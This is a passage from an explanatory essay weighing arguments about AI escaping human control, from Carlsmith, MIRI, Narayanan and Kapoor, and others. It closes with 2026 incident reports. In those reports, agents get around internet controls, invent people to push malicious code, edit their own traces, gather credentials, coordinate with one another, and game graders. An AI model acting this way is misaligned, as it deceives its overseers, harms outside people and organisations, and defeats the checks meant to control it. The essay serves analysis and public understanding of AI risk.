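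He regards such "alignment gaps" as an ordinary problem, much older than AI, that also occurs in laws and contracts. When a regulator writes a rule for an industry, clever people find a way to obey its wording while defeating its purpose. A builder paid for each house finished by June might build many of them badly. Lawmakers can amend the rule, the client can rewrite the contract, and computer scientists, he says, can reprogram a machine that is doing something wrong.

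Misalignment is often as familiar and manageable as the comparison suggests, but reprogramming works only if people notice the fault and can still correct it. Firms that benefit from a loophole sometimes hide what they are doing or lobby to keep the loophole. The comparison would be less reassuring if a capable AI system could do anything similar. Mueller's claim that machines have no purposes of their own is meant to rule this out, so his argument depends heavily on it.

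The third alleged fallacy is the assumption that AI would have unlimited physical power. A highly intelligent machine in a data centre would still need electricity, maintenance, and robots or people to act for it, and the laws of physics limit how large a computer can be and how much it can calculate. Mueller thinks people who predict catastrophe don't explain how superior intelligence would lead to control over the physical world. This objection doesn't depend on the other two, because even machines with general intelligence and purposes of their own might lack the means to overpower anyone. It applies equally to the company-control argument, because a company that relied on AI to defeat a state would need the same physical means.

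### Tools and their users

Mueller's argument is mostly about what machines can do, while Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, is more concerned with how people should think of them. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and could take power away from humans. She distinguishes between describing AI as a competitor that displaces people, as a collaborator that works alongside them, and as a tool that serves their purposes.

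Margaryan defends the third description. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct. Machines currently cannot do this, she says, so it is a mistake to attribute agency to them. She also rejects the description of AI as a collaborator, because real collaboration requires partners who are comparably capable of intentional action and moral responsibility.

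Margaryan uses "agent" in a much stricter sense than is usual in computing. A program can book flights and send emails without being an agent by her definition. She and Harari disagree partly about the word, but also about whether AI could take power.

Margaryan also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control, a recommendation that would be unnecessary if AI could only ever be a tool. She warns that people may become too dependent on AI and its built-in logic, which could reduce their autonomy and privacy. In her account, people risk losing agency to those who design and control the machines.

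Other writers who deny that machines think also worry about the people who control them. Dominik Schlienger, a researcher in Finland, says the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand. According to the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, he argues that people write every line of software, so AI is an extension of human thought. That premise is out of date, since AI now writes a great deal of software and nobody writes a model's weights by hand. But Schlienger also warns that blaming AI for harm is a way of avoiding collective responsibility, and this warning does not depend on who writes the code. In his view, AI has no independent agency and only extends human thought, and this provides "a trojan horse for whoever is controlling the machine".

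This is close to the company-control argument, but most of what Schlienger and Margaryan describe is far less severe than permanent rule by a few people, and neither tries to show that it would lead to such rule.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) is more worried about misplaced trust. He was replying to a Nature commentary that said current language models already have general intelligence because they perform well enough across enough subjects. Salvaggio prefers to say that they behave as if they were intelligent. He thinks they can still be useful. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. But a model that consoles a lonely person may leave that person more isolated, and he fears that people will rely on a model's judgement where it has none.

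Salvaggio's concession about code creates a problem for the second inference, because "as if" intelligence that is good enough to produce working software may also be good enough to produce working malware. The philosopher Luciano Floridi made this point more generally in a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, after Searle had criticised one of his books in a review that also covered one by Bostrom. Floridi agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and described them as no cleverer than a toaster. He thought the pressing question was what people's surroundings were enabling these systems to achieve, because the world had become so well suited to computers that they could replace people without understanding anything.

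### AI as normal technology

The arguments from Searle, and from Mueller on purposes, would apply however capable computer programs became. The computer scientist Cal Newport instead makes a forecast about what companies can build, which needs checking against each new generation of systems. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He is also unimpressed by the suggestion that the models will work out how to improve themselves, an idea he traces back to the 1960s.

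Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a third kind of argument, based on slow adoption and people's ability to keep AI under control. They don't deny that AI is capable or that it can do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal even though both transformed societies. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

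Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and people's use of those products, each of which happens at its own speed. For example, a laboratory might train a model that reads medical scans very well years before a hospital has bought a product based on it, changed how its doctors work and satisfied the regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind what the technology can do. This gives institutions time to notice problems and adapt.

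On control, they point to methods that engineers and organisations already use, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from the AI Futures Project, describes their position as the belief that control without alignment is enough, meaning that people could contain the damage from a system even if its training had left it pursuing the wrong thing. This is quite different from the first inference, because it accepts that AI may not do what people want and relies on people to catch it when it doesn't.

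Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, roughly the middle of the range of possibilities, and have not tried to estimate probabilities. This limits how far their essay can settle a dispute about existential risk, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance can agree with them about the median and still consider that risk far too high. They do oppose some policies such a person might want. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they consider it premature to pass laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI, because lawmakers would probably aim at the wrong problems.

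In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of jobs but not their views on safety. They explained in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption is their argument about employment. It offers much less reassurance about deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. On misuse, they argue that society can strengthen its defences, and that this will work better than trying to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands.

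They compare AI with nuclear weapons to explain why. Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that its core techniques are well known, so rivals can match the leading systems within months. They therefore want a high bar for "extraordinary" government action, such as banning a release because of harms that have not yet happened. They would rather spread defences across society than rely on one barrier.

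If an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow adoption, an AI system that had escaped its developers' control presumably could too. Arguments against that danger would then have to depend on the controls.

Another of their posts that month shows that they take recent progress seriously. Google had announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

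In a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework remains correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds its own successor. He thinks people should take this possibility seriously, but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

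After Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research its own AI was doing, Narayanan warned against reading it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He argued that handing tasks to AI is far from automating the whole process that connects them, and he expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task. He expects this to slow research, which he welcomes because it keeps people involved at enough points to stay in control.

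Narayanan thinks this balance could break in a fully closed loop, in which AI carries out the entire process of building its successor. He suggests that governments regulate that loop directly, and considers it a more practical target than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. Searle thought that the nature of computers made it impossible for them to rise up, whereas Narayanan's confidence depends on companies keeping people in the process, which a company in a race might decide not to do.

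## The case that AI could escape human control or replace human influence

The best-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI is that a company with good intentions could give an AI agent a harmless job and still lose control of it. This could happen if training gave the agent a goal slightly different from the one the company intended, and if gaining power would help the agent achieve that goal. Others think people could lose control by letting AI do more and more of the work, even if no AI system turned against them.

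### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument about power-seeking into six premises. Each has a probability, which covers the years up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them (65 per cent).
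2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 per cent).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65 per cent).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
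6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls it subjective and highly unstable. The figures are probably more useful for locating disagreements than for prediction. Someone who gave the third premise 80 per cent instead of 40 would double the result.

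Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, are far more pessimistic. MIRI's August 2025 essay *The Problem*, by Rob Bensinger and others, reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For an argument with six equally likely premises to reach an overall probability of 90 per cent, each premise must be more than 98 per cent likely.

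Carlsmith's first premise requires less than the superintelligence discussed in MIRI's essay. The AI systems would have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also have to make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would lead to. Newport's doubts about superintelligence therefore don't refute the premise, and neither does Searle's denial that computers have minds.

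Companies could in principle avoid the danger by selling only systems that answer questions and leaving people to act on the answers, but they already sell agents that do the whole job, which are worth more to customers. MIRI adds that skill at long projects is hard to separate from the pursuit of goals. A system that runs a laboratory for a year will succeed only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles nobody foresaw.

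### Why a trained system might seek power

The third premise depends on what training produces. MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured traits that helped human ancestors leave descendants. People ended up caring about other things too, such as the taste of sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food. Similarly, a model rewarded when people approve of its answers might end up pursuing something that merely went along with approval during training.

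MIRI distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. Developers might reward the wrong thing, as in Mueller's boat race example, or they might reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else. MIRI considers the second problem more fundamental because developers have no way to put a particular goal into a model or check that it is there.

The comparison with evolution shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it is weak evidence that one usually will. Evolution could not look ahead, whereas developers can test a model, change its training and try again. A related warning is that humans might end up like chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people make many choices about how they build AI.

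MIRI replies that the good behaviour developers see may be shallow. A tiger trained not to attack has learned to connect certain actions with certain results, but has not learned to care whether its trainer lives. Carlsmith gives his lowest probabilities to this premise and the fifth, so he and MIRI differ most on these two.

Wrong goals would matter less if AI systems stayed within their limits. Like Häggström, MIRI uses a chess program, Stockfish, to explain why they might not. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win. Likewise, a system with almost any long-term goal would do better with more money, more computing power and no interruptions. Shutting it down or retraining it towards a different goal would usually stop it from reaching its original one.

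Mueller objects that a computer has nothing at stake when someone switches it off. That may be true, but the argument depends only on the system being good at working out what would make its plan fail, and a shutdown would make it fail.

The argument is weaker for small jobs. An agent that has to book a flight by noon gains almost nothing from taking over a data centre, and fighting its user would make the booking less likely. Carlsmith limits his claim to agents that are strategic enough and plan in suitable ways. The danger therefore depends partly on how much open-ended work companies give to AI, such as running a business or improving AI itself, where more resources nearly always help.

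Carlsmith fears this more than an ordinary accident because a capable system that sought power would look for ways around whatever people did to stop it. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Whether people could correct it in time

Mueller, Narayanan and Kapoor all rely on people to notice faults and fix them. MIRI replies that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give an AI system a real chance to take over. If a candidate for high office knows you are watching, how they use power in a board game is very weak evidence of whether they would abuse real power. Similarly, an AI system's behaviour when it cannot take over may be weak evidence of what it would do if it could. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some systems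 will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this could behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over.

In a long debate about this under *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one defender of the essay compared developers to people raising a dragon in a city. The defender argued that even if the dragon was gentle when it was small, they can't find out whether their methods work on a dragon that can burn down the city until they have one, and that this is true whether it takes a day or ten years to grow up.

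A critic answered that a change of circumstances does not by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The defender would have to show why safety methods should fail at the point where AI becomes able to take over. This is a good reply to the dragon analogy, which assumes that point is special. But the critic accepted that the situation would be much more frightening if the systems were already working against their developers, because they would then hide the faults people were looking for.

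The essay also claims that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. Another critic pointed out that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, and a defender conceded that the passage was exaggerated. If AI stayed near human ability for several years, people would have time to study its faults and use it to strengthen their defences. One participant thought that three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Something like this period had begun by late 2026, though how much it helps will depend on how long it lasts and how people use it.

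An AI system that people failed to correct would still have to overpower them to take control. MIRI suggests imagining superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people and do about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow this nation down, so it would not get results ten thousand times faster. Much of the dispute about whether AI could overpower people is over how large this slowdown would be.

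Defeat would not necessarily mean extinction. MIRI argues that it would probably lead there because a victorious system would probably be as indifferent to people as builders are to the weeds on a construction site. People need land, energy, water and food, and the system could use much of this for something else. People might also build a rival AI if the system left them alone.

MIRI argues that the chance to trade with AI would not guarantee human survival. Some people are reassured by the economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker partner. But the stronger side may gain more by taking what the weaker side has. People found horses useful until they had cars, and then got rid of most of them. MIRI's argument assumes that the AI would not care about people, which depends on what its training had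 produced.

Carlsmith counts both extinction and permanent human disempowerment as catastrophes, so his argument does not require extinction. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should keep power forever.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system sought power. Markets, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could run without people.

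Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee bought in a rich country. Farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages to supply it, and the buyer pays for it with money earned from their own work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If workers lost most of that income to AI, businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

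The same could happen to a state. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hadshar, suggest that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. Suppose a democracy now gets 80 per cent of its revenue (an invented figure) from taxes on people's wages and spending. If workers go on strike or fall ill, the government immediately loses revenue. Schools and hospitals are expensive, but they partly pay for themselves through higher tax revenue.

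Companies then begin to replace their staff with AI because they fear losing business to competitors that have already cut their costs. None of them intends to weaken democracy. Companies that insist on checking every AI decision fall behind. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

Twenty years later, 80 per cent of the revenue comes from AI profits. The treasury now loses a lot of money if a large AI company moves abroad, but very little if workers strike. For the finance ministry, schools and hospitals have become mostly a cost. The public can still vote for a government that would tax the companies more and share out the money, but voters have less bargaining power each year they fail to act. The companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the state can also use AI to influence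 people.

Oil states are a partial comparison. The Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services out of oil and give their citizens little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one, so depending on oil money doesn't automatically destroy democracy where it is already strong. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay tax and defend the country, so it cannot show what would happen if that need disappeared.

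Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people live well on investments or payments from the state, but AI systems make most economic decisions and human wishes have less and less effect on the economy. In the harsher one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Because the harm comes from many systems rather than a single failure, much of the protection in that model comes from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

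An obvious objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power, politics and culture affect one another, so the institutions people would use to resist might already have weakened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt it. Angry voters could restrict AI while their votes still counted, or a collapse in consumer spending could bankrupt the companies investing in it. The process would have to continue without provoking a revolt until a revolt could no longer succeed. That is possible, but Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible.

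Their argument also complicates the fear of company rule. They doubt that anyone could closely supervise so many fast, complex AI workers. If they are right, owners and executives might keep their titles and wealth but lose their influence along with everyone else, because AI systems would make the important decisions.

### Misuse by outsiders

AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what a malicious user asked. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies that are now too difficult for most of them. He thinks many people dismiss existential risk too quickly because they find it implausible that AI would turn against humanity. He also worries that much alignment work, although well meant, speeds up progress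 towards catastrophic capabilities. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is a better product, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

Terrorists, criminals or a hostile state could do the damage without any connection to the company that built the AI. This danger doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, so it would exist even if AI is only a tool. The attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards or use a model whose weights anyone can download, and then overcome everyone else's defences. Even an attack that killed millions of people would usually be a global catastrophe, not an existential one.

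### How competition between companies adds to the danger

Even a company that doesn't want to rule anyone can make it more likely that AI will escape human control or replace human influence. A developer that delays a product to make it safer bears the whole loss from the delay but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a collective-action problem.

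A hypothetical example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose six months of extra testing would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The testing is worth $100 billion to the world. But the owners of a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the testing is worth only $5 billion to them. If the delay would cost them $10 billion in lost sales, they are better off skipping it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the same research, recommends rules such as liability and compulsory insurance, which would make safety less of a competitive disadvantage.

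One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted was more hopeful. Developers have a common interest in avoiding an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public reaction would hurt all of them. The expert suggested that they could set up a jointly owned insurer and police one another through it, but was less sure what would work between countries. Such an arrangement might well prevent medium-sized accidents, but it would do less about a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

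MIRI cites OpenAI as an example of what happens to safety work in practice. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and admitted that its existing methods would not be enough. Ten months later it disbanded the team after a wave of resignations, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, accused it of neglecting safety. MIRI is a critic of the industry, and one case cannot show that competition was the cause, but one would expect events like these if competition were undermining safety work.

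Companies also tend to use their strongest models internally before selling them, including for research on the next generation. A misaligned model might therefore get its first real opportunities to escape human control during internal use, before any outsider has examined it.

A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about another. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whether a company or an army built it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. If so, transferring AI from companies to the state would not help. Perfectly obedient AI would prevent misaligned power-seeking, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

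| Argument | Who acts | Mechanism | Endpoint | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | A few owners or executives | Loyal AI replaces the people who could refuse to cooperate | Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone else | Shared access to strong AI, checks for secret loyalties, laws that take effect in time |
| Misaligned power-seeking | AI systems with unintended goals | The systems gain resources and resist correction because this helps them reach their goals | Permanent disempowerment or extinction | Reliable ways to set and check an AI system's goals, or a halt to development |
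| Gradual disempowerment | Many companies, governments and consumers, with no common plan | Institutions stop needing people and gradually stop serving them | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction | Income and political influence that don't depend on people's work |
| Misuse by outsiders | Terrorists, criminals or hostile states | AI makes mass harm easier to cause | Usually a global catastrophe, extinction at worst | Limits on access to dangerous abilities, stronger public defences |

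### How specialists rank the threats

In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody took any new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones.

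The study had no category called loss of control. The nearest was AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. These were the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for that category and four others:

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
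| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranks slightly above AI pursuing its own goals, but the difference is too small to mean much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The two figures also come from partly different groups, since 125 of the experts said they knew about AI pursuing its own goals and only 80 about power centralisation. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

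The categories also do not match the arguments very well. The power centralisation category includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, which are much more likely than permanent rule by a few companies. The dangerous capabilities category includes abilities that a misaligned system might use, so it covers part of the fear of losing control.

"Catastrophic" also meant something much less severe than existential. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses qualified. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told the experts to judge by the most severe type of harm, so a large enough financial loss counted even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled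 forecasters do.

Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) announced the results in a forum post. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every cause of these harms instead of AI alone. If not, the experts might be counting dangers that already existed and that people now associate with AI because it is involved in nearly everything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a similar range of threats, from biased algorithms to loss of control, but does not rank them by probability. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger disasters have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030 that kills around 800 million people. They also cite a tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Neither estimate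 includes futures in which people survive but can never remove the AI systems or company owners that rule them.

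## Whether a programmed tool can still be dangerous

People who take the tool view tend to argue either that AI is a program and so does only what people want, or that it is not truly intelligent and so cannot be dangerous. For years the debate over the first argument relied on small examples such as Mueller's boat race. By late 2026 there was much better evidence from both experiments and accidents.

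### Models that learn to please their grader

In training, a model's outputs are often rewarded according to an automatic grader. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it could instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the model behaves the same way in either case, so nobody can tell from its behavior which it has learned.

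*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its developers' wishes or aims to please its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded only finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model followed its developers' wishes, the copy trained on the first set would keep the promise more often than the other copy. If it aimed to please the grader, the first copy would break the promise more often.

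The researchers could have put all this in the instructions instead, but a capable model might not have believed it, or might have recognised it as a test and changed its behaviour.

The researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning. The earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For the later version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests about trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The later versions again sided more with the grader on average, while the influence of users and developers changed comparatively little.

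These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the product customers used. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. The 9 per cent figure is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that a developer who rewards honesty can get a good deal of it. But this honesty depends on the grader, and may disappear when there is no grader or the grader cannot detect a lie. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that training on more varied cases, the usual remedy, would be enough. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets as much reward as one that does what its developers want, so training does not favour the second.

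In this experiment, what people wanted differed from what they supposedly rewarded, and the later version mostly followed the reward. A defender of the tool view could fairly reply that people wrote the grader, so the model was still doing what they had told it to do, but the first inference is about what people want.

### Two accidents in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models could do for an attacker. In July 2026 it asked agents to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

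In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it judged that several cases came close to causing it.

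AISI had made this easier than normal by deliberately allowing internet access, switching off the filters that usually block cyberattacks, and giving no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

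Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise. Such a mistake would be less worrying than a willingness to harm real people. They replayed the episode in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 out of 25 runs.

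Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training and how much from recognising tests.

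The other accident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal tests of their hacking ability, agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents that OpenAI had set to work separately also left one another messages and began to divide the work.

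The agents were largely trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They carried on because they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of further intrusion did not raise their scores. The agents acted on what they thought the grader would reward, which closely resembles what Højmark and colleagues found in the laboratory.

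Some agents refused to take part because they judged the intrusion unethical. Another stopped when it noted that its instructions did not cover attacks on outsiders, then resumed after an agent with no authority to approve the attack posted its approval.

Some agents also dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group later. This is a small example of what Carlsmith and MIRI fear, that a system with almost any goal will benefit from more resources. But it is weak evidence for their larger claim, because access to other computers is especially valuable in a hacking test. Neither accident came close to causing a global catastrophe.

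### How soon people find and correct the faults

Mueller can accept all of this, since he expects people to notice such faults and reprogram the machine.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits his description. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI quarantined the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold. It found that models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and software they have in ChatGPT. If OpenAI's current monitoring had been running on these tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. So part of the problem was that people had not used protections they already had.

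The same events show that discovery can be slow. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, Claude had been told, falsely, that it was in a simulation without internet access.

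| Incident | Start | First noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts against outsiders in AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | AISI stopped all the runs |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet | 12 May 2026 | Late May 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face in July, then a full investigation from 19 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gets into an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic told those affected and searched more widely |

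The OpenAI case is the hardest to reconcile with Mueller's argument. A team noticed the behaviour within weeks, but the people who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. Noticing the fault and making a repair did not stop the agents from breaking into another company's systems a few days later.

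Correcting a model's general tendencies has been harder than stopping a particular run. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on at least some hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a figure of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI did not find that more capable models clearly cheated more, which suggests that training methods make a large difference and that greater ability does not inevitably lead to disobedience. But researchers had reported cheating by leading models more than a year earlier, and developers had still not eliminated it. Asking the models about their cheating was of limited use, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

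Anthropic had a similar experience. It attributes its incidents partly to a tendency to find convenient reasons why an action is acceptable and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models.

How often such incidents happen depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test, or about one in five. When Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, it found three incidents. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. These figures measure slightly different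 things, and a search can miss incidents it wasn't designed to detect. Still, serious misbehaviour seems to be very rare overall but fairly common when a capable model has a very hard task, open internet access and few safeguards.

It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, since AISI looked at one kind of attack and OpenAI at many kinds of restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

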